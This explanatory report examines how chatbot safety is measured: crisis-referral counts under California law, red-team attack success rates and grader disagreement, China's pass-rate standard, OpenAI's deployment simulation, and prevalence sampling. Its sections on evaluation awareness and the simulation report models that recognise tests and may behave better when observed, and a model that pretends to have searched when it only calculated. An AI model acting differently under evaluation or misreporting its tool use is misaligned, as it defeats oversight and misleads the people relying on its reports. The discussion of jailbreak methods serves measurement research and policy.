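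The law also requires the report to include "only the information listed", and the list does not include the number of users or conversations. This restriction was already in the early 2025 draft, so it did not come from the September compromise. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation, but the law does not require them to report the results. An operator could perhaps describe its filter's settings and error rates as part of its protocols, though the law does not require this.

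Suppose two operators each have the same users as the invented service, but one uses the original filter and the other uses the retuned one. Over 52 weeks, the first would report about 3.07 million referrals and the second about 940,000. Anyone comparing the two on the office's website might wrongly conclude that the first service attracts three times as many people in distress, or looks after them three times as well.

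Sudden changes are also hard to notice in a yearly total. If the first operator's flags doubled for one week, its yearly total would rise by less than 2%.

The law gives operators some reason to use filters that trigger easily. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so operators risk a lawsuit if they fail to show a crisis message, but the law sets no penalty for showing one needlessly. Publishing the counts may push the other way if operators worry that a high number will look bad. Until the first reports appear, it is hard to say which pressure will be stronger.

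### Bills that could change the duty

AB 1988, introduced in the California Assembly in 2026, would add a second annual report from 1 January 2028. It concerns "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate that a user intends or wants to harm themselves or others. Operators would have to judge these statements by context, not by keywords alone. The user would get a warning after the first statement. If they made a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case.

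The bill text on GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) would require operators to report every crisis expression they detect, the length and conditions of each pause, and any action they take in response. This would restore something close to the count of detected ideation that SB 243 lost. The figures on action could also include cases where an operator alerted the authorities, which a count of banned accounts omits. But the bill does not require the total number of conversations, an estimate of missed cases or any figure on the chatbot's own replies.

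False alarms would matter more under AB 1988 than under SB 243, because each pause would cut off a user and occupy a moderator. An operator would have a reason to make its filter flag fewer messages, which could lower its count of crisis expressions even if users expressed crises just as often.

The bill may well have failed. It passed the Assembly, but its author cancelled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026, and the legislature's record lists the last one as the final hearing.

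CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) records that a different bill was enacted on 10 September 2026. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must undergo independent child safety audits. This restores outside checks in one area, but the audit reports that the Attorney General obtains will be confidential, and the summary of the law mentions no check on the referral count.

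SB 1119 also seems to leave the count in place. According to its title in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the bill amends Section 22602 and adds a new chapter, while the reporting duty is in Section 22603. Another bill, SB 300, would also amend only Section 22602, and LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026) shows it before an Assembly committee in July. Operators have to count the notices they issue under Section 22602, so an amendment that changes when a notice is due would still affect the count.

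## Red-team and test-set pass rates

The number of crisis referrals varies with what users type. Testers remove that variation by choosing the prompts themselves and sending the same ones to each version of a model. They can then report the pass rate or the share of prompts on which the model behaved badly, which red-teaming researchers call the attack success rate. The invented chatbot has a 95% pass rate on prompts about suicide, so its attack success rate is 5%.

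Either figure depends on four choices:

1. which prompts to send
2. how many times to try each one
3. who or what grades the replies
4. what the grader should count as a failure

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. If one firm reports a pass rate of 95% and another reports 90%, the gap may come from the models or from differences in how the firms tested them.

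### Prompts and attempts

Some prompts in safety tests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues reread a published set of 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI firms' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, and they considered seven of the others borderline and two harmless. A model that gives helpful tips on dating apps fails this test, even though the answer harms nobody.

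Easy prompts distort the rate in the other direction. If the invented firm doubled its test set by adding prompts its chatbot never gets wrong, its failure rate would halve to 2.5%, much as the homework contract halved its rate of harmful replies per conversation.

The number of attempts matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of producing a failure and the attempts are independent, then over *n* attempts:

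chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of giving a bad reply on each independent attempt at a prompt, the chance of at least one bad reply in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A firm that tries each prompt once would therefore report a pass rate of about 99%, while one that tries each prompt 100 times and counts the prompt as failed if any reply is bad would report about 37% for the same model.

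Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison in a well-known paper, which reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of prompts and an older attack on 31%. The new attack was scored on the most harmful-looking of 392 replies to each prompt, while the older one was scored on a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

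Sending a prompt repeatedly can raise the failure rate much as a clever attack does. In another study, a small version of Meta's Llama 2 failed on 31% of the 160 prompts when researchers sent each one once, without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same prompts 50 times each, with the model set to give more random replies, and got at least one bad reply to 83% of them. The best of the 17 purpose-built attacks in the earlier study reached 88%, though that study used a different grader.

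The 63% figure relies on every prompt having the same 1% chance of producing a failure. Suppose instead that a test has 100 prompts, of which one always produces a failure and the other 99 never do. Then 1% of prompts produce a failure when each is tried once, and still only 1% do when each is tried a hundred times. A regulator can't use a single-attempt pass rate to tell these two models apart, but could if the firm also reported how often each prompt produced a failure over repeated attempts.

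The right number of attempts depends on whose behaviour the test should imitate. A person in distress may ask a question once or twice, while someone trying to build a weapon can write a script that asks it thousands of times.

### Graders and definitions of failure

People can't read every reply in a large test, so firms and researchers mostly use software to grade them. An automated grader makes the same two kinds of error as the filter in the invented service, and these errors distort a failure rate just as they distort a filter count.

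Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the grader judges about 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The grader catches 90% of the first system's failures but wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable replies, compared with 76% and 16% for the second system. Another team found a similar difference in practice. Its graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe replies for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. So even two firms that use the same grader may not get comparable results.

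*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight graders on identical replies from two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The replies were to prompts with a computer-generated string of characters added as an attack. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model. A regulator who required a 95% pass rate would have passed or failed the same model depending on the grader.

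| Grader | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Apparently safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (the study's first author) | 4.2% | 5.0% | Little difference |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama-3 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama-2 |

The two automated graders in the table disagree with the human grader for different reasons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 replies that the human had labelled harmful, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama-3 replies that the human had not, and 32 of these appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. The tool scores the reply alone, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. Only the gap between OpenAI's tool and the human remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

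Some graders give a score instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose the cutoff. Using a grader that scored replies from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

The study used one human labeller, one set of English prompts and two models that are now old, so the spread could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Its evidence on large differences is more reassuring. All eight graders scored a much stronger attack, which alters the model's internal workings so that it stops refusing, far above the weaker one, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

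Automated graders are least accurate on the replies that count towards an attack success rate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with more than 6,000 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any grader should get right. Accuracy over a whole test should therefore be higher, but errors among the flagged replies directly affect the reported attack success rate.

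More attempts also give the grader more chances to be wrong. One of the attacks in that study makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, it would record about ten successes in 10,000 attempts even if the model never produced anything harmful.

The last choice is what counts as a failure. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Many of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the matter to the grader. Some graders count any reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, while others count only text that could plausibly cause harm. In one example from the review, a model asked for fake news wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A grader that looks only for refusals would count this as a successful attack.

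The stricter definition is closer to the harm that a regulator cares about, but harder to apply. A labeller who can't program can't tell whether malicious code would run. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided this problem by counting any attempt to comply as a failure, even if the instructions would not work. Wan and colleagues varied the rule with the severity of the request. They counted any usable-looking steps towards a weapon as a failure, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm.

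### Pass rates in China's GB/T 45654

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to generative AI services for the public. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. These include incitement to subvert state power, several kinds of discrimination, breaches of business ethics and danger to another person's physical or mental health.

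Appendix B describes how to test for this. The appendix is "for reference", so a firm may have some room to use other methods.

| What the test checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum number of questions drawn | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs free of the 31 risks, with people grading | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% pass |
| Outputs free of the 31 risks, with software grading | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% pass |
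| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The last row is a sensible addition because its 5% limit rules out a model that refuses every question, which would pass the other three tests but be useless. The questions that a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, where a cautious firm might otherwise have its model refuse them all.

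Suppose a model passes 900 of 1,000 questions. The usual 95% confidence interval is:

0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.9 ± 0.019

If a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is about 88% to 92%, so it may well score below 90% on a larger set of similar questions. A model with a true pass rate of 89% would still get at least 900 right on about one in six random sets of 1,000 questions.

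The interval covers only the variation that comes from randomly drawing questions from the bank. The difference between the bank and real use is probably much larger, and the interval doesn't include it. Users don't ask about the 31 risks in the bank's proportions, and most ask about other things.

An overall pass rate can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The bank needs only 20 questions on danger to another person's physical or mental health, the listed risk closest to self-harm. A random draw of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten of them. The invented chatbot could fail all ten and still score 99%.

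The standard requires both software and people to do the grading, but firms can write their own questions, and the test method does not set a number of attempts per question. Two services that both report 92% have therefore met the same limit, but possibly with very different tests.

Training can widen the gap between a model's test results and its behaviour in use. The standard suggests, as a safety measure, optimising the model on a bank of risky test questions and then testing it again. This is a reasonable way to fix known faults, but if the same questions then appear in the official assessment, the pass rate will rise more than the model's behaviour improves on questions it has not seen. Appendix B asks for updates to the question banks at least monthly, which should limit the problem if the new questions are really different.

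CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre that translates Chinese AI policy, considers it unclear whether firms rushing to release new models will follow China's generative AI standards.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI published a study of a different kind of test, which takes its prompts from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

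1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an existing model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Use an automated grader to count how often the new replies show each kind of bad behaviour. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

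The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and nine concerned conduct, such as lying about a tool's results.

The researchers compared the forecasts with a conventional test made of hard prompts, real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Nine of the content categories had such a test, giving 27 comparisons across the three changes of model. For each comparison, they checked whether the method had correctly predicted if the behaviour would become more or less common.

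| Comparisons | Simulation correct | Hard prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The second row, derived from the study's data but not reported in it, shows that one category produced much of the gap. No model failed the hard prompts on extremism, so the failure rate on that test was 0% every time and could not predict a change in either direction. A firm could fix this weakness by writing harder prompts.

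The 92% figure also applies only to large changes, and nobody knows before release which changes will be large, so the figure for all 27 comparisons is a better guide to how much a regulator could trust a new forecast.

The self-harm category shows how loosely a test can follow real use:

| Model | Hard prompts failed | Simulation's forecast, per 100,000 replies | Real rate, per 100,000 replies |
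|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | – | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.2% | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, failures on the hard prompts rose by about 40% while the real rate hardly changed. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures on the hard prompts fell by almost three-quarters and the real rate fell by about a quarter. The simulation was also inaccurate here, with a forecast for GPT-5.2 that was almost four times too low. Because there were only a few cases per 100,000 replies, chance accounts for some of the movement in the last two columns.

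Across all categories, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, with an average error of 1.75 times. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real settings, such as how the model's tools behave, and think better engineering could remove many of them.

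An alternative that takes much less work than the simulation is to assume that every rate will stay where it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this method in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. The simulation is therefore useful for predicting changes, but a firm that expects few changes gains little from it.

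The results also warrant caution because OpenAI's staff designed the method, ran it on OpenAI's models and graded the results with an OpenAI model. They registered their plans publicly in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results, and they report several unfavourable ones. But after GPT-5.4's release, they improved the simulation and replaced their forecasts, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were significantly better than estimates from the hard prompts (p = 0.047 after corrections), but the original forecasts were not (p = 0.13).

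The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data. The "real rate" counts only the replies that the grader flagged, so a type of bad reply that the grader always misses would be absent from both the forecast and the check.

Outside evaluators can't easily repeat the work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally have no access to private conversations, so firms hold the best evidence. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44, and the method correctly picked which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A regulator could use this as a rough check on a firm's own forecast.

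### Models that recognise a test

A pass rate is a poor guide to real use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Conventional tests are easy to detect. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. An advantage of starting simulated conversations with real openings is that the model labelled them as tests at a rate close to that for real conversations.

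This experiment shows that the model could recognise a test when asked, but not that it would notice one unprompted. To check for this, the researchers searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test. They found such statements in 1% to 27% of the tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, and in about 0.02% of real conversations.

A model may also detect a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found that it differed between test prompts and real ones. Yet at least 94% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs would contain one. A firm that finds no mention of testing in its model's reasoning therefore has only weak evidence that the model did not detect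 the test.

It is less clear whether detecting a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In some experiments, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, and models that mention a test often behave more safely. In others, the effect on open models' answers was small at most. The results may conflict partly because the studies measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models, which found at least three kinds of awareness that were only weakly related.

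If models behave better when tested, pass rates will be too high, and nobody yet knows by how much. Heidari and colleagues report, citing Anthropic, that an outside group declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

### Rare and severe misuse

Tests have a clear advantage where the harm is severe and real examples are scarce. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it, but on the invented service, which has 10 million conversations a week, it would happen about once a week.

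A red team can test how a model responds to dangerous requests before the model has any users. If the concern is that it might help somebody make a biological weapon, testers can ask for that help directly, in hundreds of ways. They can also use the methods of determined attackers, who would be too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary traffic.

The individual failures are more informative than the rate for this purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof", because one successful attack shows that a weakness exists, however the testers chose their prompts. A firm can then fix the fault and repeat the attack to see whether the fix worked.

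A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that does, because the model may be safe or the testers may have had too little time or skill. A 100% pass rate after two days of testing by three generalists is much weaker evidence of safety than the same rate after two months by specialists, so a regulator needs to know how skilled the testers were and how long they spent.

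## Measuring behaviour in real conversations

Even a very good test can't show how often a chatbot behaves badly in real use. To estimate that behaviour rate, a firm has to examine a sample of real conversations, much as a polling company interviews a few thousand voters:

1. Draw conversations at random from a fixed period, such as a week.
2. Run a classifier over the sample to label each conversation as a case or a non-case.
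3. Have people label a smaller random sample, and compare their labels with the classifier's to estimate its sensitivity and specificity.
4. Correct the classifier's count for its errors.
5. Report the corrected rate with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.

People should not see the classifier's answers in step 3, because that would make them more likely to agree with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI systems that recommend products, has this problem because its labelling form showed people the verdict of the AI judge (a language model that labels text).

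### Correcting for the classifier's errors

If the firm knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to divide up the human labels that narrows the interval.

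The invented service's filter flags 58,950 of 10 million conversations, or 0.5895%. With its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99.5%:

(0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 ÷ 0.895 = 0.001

The formula gives the true share of 0.1%, or 10,000 conversations with signs of suicidal intent. But if the firm enters a specificity of 99.45% instead of 99.5%, the estimate drops to about 0.04%, and at 99.4% it falls below zero. To estimate specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, the firm would need human labels on about 76,000 non-cases. An error in sensitivity affects the estimate much less here. Entering 80% instead of 90% raises it only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

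In the audit of recommenders, three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero, which is impossible for a rate, because specificity was estimated from only three labelled items.

Low sensitivity makes the true fault rate hard to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge monitoring agents that handled real transactions, and found that it caught about a fifth of the fault patterns it should have. If such a judge flags 10% of replies, the true share of faulty replies could be between 29% and 56%. This range is only a rough illustration, because the formula needs the share of faulty replies caught, and the paper reports the share of fault patterns. In one part of the data the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true rate from that.

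A firm should also collect fresh human labels when it changes its model, because the grader's old error rates may no longer apply. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them requires the grader to make the same errors on both models' replies. The grader that kept mistaking Claude 2.1's safe replies for harmful ones would not meet that condition.

### Sampling in layers

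Harmful replies are much rarer than conversations about suicide. Suppose the invented firm wants to estimate its 500 harmful replies to within 20%, so that the 95% interval runs from about 400 to 600. Assuming that reviewers label perfectly, a plain random sample needs:

number of labels = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² × (1 − share) ÷ share

The firm has to find about 96 harmful replies, and only 1 conversation in 20,000 contains one, so it has to label about 1.9 million conversations. At two minutes each, that is 64,000 hours of reading.

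The filter can reduce the work by dividing the conversations into flagged and unflagged groups. If harmful replies are spread evenly over the true cases, 450 of the 500 are in the flagged group, where 1 conversation in 131 contains a harmful reply. The same formula then gives about 12,500 labels, which would take a little over 400 hours.

| Where the firm samples | Labels needed | What it has to assume about missed cases |
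|---|---|---|
| All conversations, at random | 1.9 million | Nothing |
| Both layers, with the best split | 290,000 | Nothing |
| Flagged layer only | 12,500 | The chatbot answers them no worse |

All three figures ignore a correction for sampling a large part of a limited population, which would reduce each by less than a fifth.

Layering alone therefore cuts the labelling work by a factor of six to seven. The rest of the reduction comes from skipping the unflagged conversations, which is safe only if the assumption in the last column holds. The firm finds about 450 harmful replies in the flagged layer and divides by the filter's sensitivity of 90% to estimate a total of 500. This requires a good estimate of the sensitivity, and the 12,500 labels don't include the work of obtaining one.

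There are two reasons to doubt the assumption. First, a message that is too indirect for the filter to recognise may also be too indirect for the chatbot, which might then take a question about bridges literally. Second, firms treat flagged conversations differently. OpenAI redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models, and if a firm used the same detector to redirect conversations and to choose which ones to sample, it would examine only those that had received the extra protection. However, the chatbot could do better in the missed conversations than in the sampled ones if the missed ones were mostly mild and easy to answer well.

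If the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 20% of the 1,000 missed cases instead of 5%, the true total becomes 650, but the firm still reports about 500.

A check that takes less reviewing is to add a separate sample of conversations that scored just below the filter's threshold. If 800 of the 1,000 missed cases were among the 200,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations, a random 25,000 of those would contain about 100 missed cases. Reviewers would expect to find 5 harmful replies if 5% of missed cases had one, and 20 if 20% did. That is enough to notice a large difference, but not to measure it precisely.

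*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor classifier makes layered sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, provided that people label a random sample in every layer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a version without fixed layers. Riskier items have a higher chance of selection, and each selected item is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 items. This is efficient when the risk scores are good, but one violation in an item with a 1 in 100,000 chance would change the estimate a lot.

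### OpenAI's disclosure of October 2025

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of sensitive conversation, based on real ChatGPT traffic, alongside results from its deliberately hard tests.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
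| Estimated fall in non-compliant replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians on hard conversations | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Pass rate on hard automated tests, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

The 0.15% figure for suicide covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the 0.05% figure for messages also includes implicit signs. The groups overlap because one user can show several kinds of distress. "Non-compliant" means a reply did not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines, so the category may include replies that were clumsy but harmless.

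More than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that these small percentages amount to 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal plans.

OpenAI reported its test scores separately from its traffic estimates, and regulators should do the same because the two can differ considerably. On the psychosis tests, failures fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, while the estimated fall in real traffic was 65%. For suicide, the results were closer, with a fall of 61% on the tests and an estimated 65% in real traffic. The clinicians' figures are not directly comparable with either set because their baseline is the older GPT-4o, while the others use an earlier version of GPT-5.

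The main omission is the rate of non-compliant replies in real traffic. OpenAI published how far this rate fell, but not its level before or after. A 65% fall could take it from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI also gave no uncertainty intervals for the traffic estimates and no sensitivity or specificity for its detectors, although it acknowledged that it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of such rare conversations. If its detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users and OpenAI did not correct for this, a third of the reported 0.15% would be false alarms.

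The clinicians' labels were also uncertain. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If two clinicians make independent errors at the same rate, agreement of 74% implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time. Reviewers with that error rate would label replies as harmful in about 18% of the invented service's conversations about suicide, where the true figure is 5%. Reviewers would probably make fewer errors on ordinary conversations than on the hard ones OpenAI chose, but a firm that uses human labels to correct its classifier should also report how often its reviewers disagree.

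Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for giving little detail about its method and not committing to regular updates. Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, called for regular publication. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, he had already warned that AI firms are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. A fixed schedule would help because outsiders would notice if a firm didn't publish its results for a bad quarter.

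### Later figures from AI firms

OpenAI does not seem to have updated its estimates of how many users show these signs. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still multiplied the old 0.15% by the new number of users to get about 1.35 million people a week, which assumes that the share had not changed in ten months.

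Most of OpenAI's newer figures come from tests. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents test conversations developed with more than 80 mental health experts. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

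OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, uses real traffic, but the published figures mostly concern time. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, and in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes. That figure doesn't measure how many would have done so without the reminder. On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that when its test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

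The closest thing to a published behaviour rate is the 3.7 to 5.6 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 that OpenAI found in real traffic for its deployment simulation. Dividing these by the October estimate of 50 messages per 100,000 with signs of suicidal thoughts does not reliably show that about one such message in ten got an unsafe reply. The two figures use different definitions and samples, and an unsafe reply about self-harm need not follow a message that OpenAI's detector would have flagged.

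Anthropic has also published more about tests than about real conversations. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single test messages that showed clear risk, and in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it gives no rate for real users.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, looked for a broader kind of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The study mainly measured the potential for harm because the researchers usually couldn't see what users went on to believe or do.

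Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up ratings than average. A firm that looked for such conversations among user complaints would therefore miss many of them. The share of rated conversations with this potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people who submit ratings may also have changed.

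### Prevalence rates on social media

Social media firms have published rates from sampled traffic for years. Meta defines prevalence as the estimated share of content views that showed something against its rules, so a post that breaks the rules counts in proportion to its views. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* gives a similar reason for counting views instead of removal times, since a video can reach thousands of people within hours or stay up all day and reach a hundred.

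Meta's reviewers label samples of views, and Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely. Two people may review the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta publishes a 95% range for each rate, or only an upper limit if violations are very rare.

Prevalence figures can reveal changes that would be indistinguishable from changes in enforcement in a count of removed posts. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to its use of language models in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to real-world events. The ranges support the claim that the rates changed, but not Meta's explanations.

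The ranges also leave out some kinds of error. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* shows that the company first estimated violent and graphic content at 0.05–0.06% of views on Facebook for the third quarter of 2020, then revised the estimate to about 0.07%. The revised figure is outside the original range, which accounted only for sampling error.

YouTube's violative view rate is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube calculated it. A classifier gave videos risk scores, and YouTube sorted views into four layers by score, with a fifth for videos that had no score. People reviewed a random sample from every layer, thousands of views a day in total, and YouTube adjusted the sample sizes daily using the previous 90 days' results. For early 2021 the rate was 0.18%, plus or minus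 0.01 percentage points.

Barnett's simulation suggests that the layers help only moderately when a firm samples from all of them. For a hypothetical population with a violation rate of 0.2%, 4,000 views sampled in layers gave an estimate about as precise as 6,800 views chosen at random. YouTube can accept this moderate gain because its violations are more common than the hypothetical chatbot's harmful replies, which occur in 0.005% of conversations.

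Google paid for Barnett's review, and he did not examine the underlying data, the details of the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. Meta went somewhat further by having an outside auditor check its figures. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the auditor concluded that Meta had fairly stated its metrics, including prevalence, for the last quarter of 2021.

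An AI firm could copy much of this, but social media has a large advantage because reviewers can mostly look at posts that many people have already seen. Meta's prevalence figures exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, the part of its business most like a chatbot.

### Privacy and outside checks

Reading someone's conversation about suicide is a serious intrusion. Random sampling extends that intrusion to people whose conversations nobody had a reason to inspect, but a firm has to include them to find missed cases. The firm can remove names and limit access to trained reviewers, but a detailed account of someone's life may still identify them.

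Anthropic avoids much of this by having Claude read the conversations. Its tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), has Claude answer researchers' questions about each conversation and shows people only the grouped answers. In spring 2026, three outside research groups used it to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. The groups tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude.

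Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to name one each time, and therefore recommends including an option for "nothing notable". The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially. Dropping small groups protects users but could hide rare harms. A sample of 250,000 conversations from the invented service would contain only about 12 harmful replies, which might be too few to appear in the results.

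In a limited test of the privacy protections, a team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the grouped results and failed.

Checking the labels is the harder problem for a rare harm. For an earlier study of about 4.5 million randomly sampled conversations, Anthropic aimed for more than 80% agreement between Claude's labels and people's on WildChat. That target may be adequate for a common topic, but a classifier that labelled every conversation harmless would agree with a perfect reviewer on 99.995% of the invented service's conversations and find none of the 500 harmful replies. A regulator should ask for sensitivity and specificity instead of an agreement rate.

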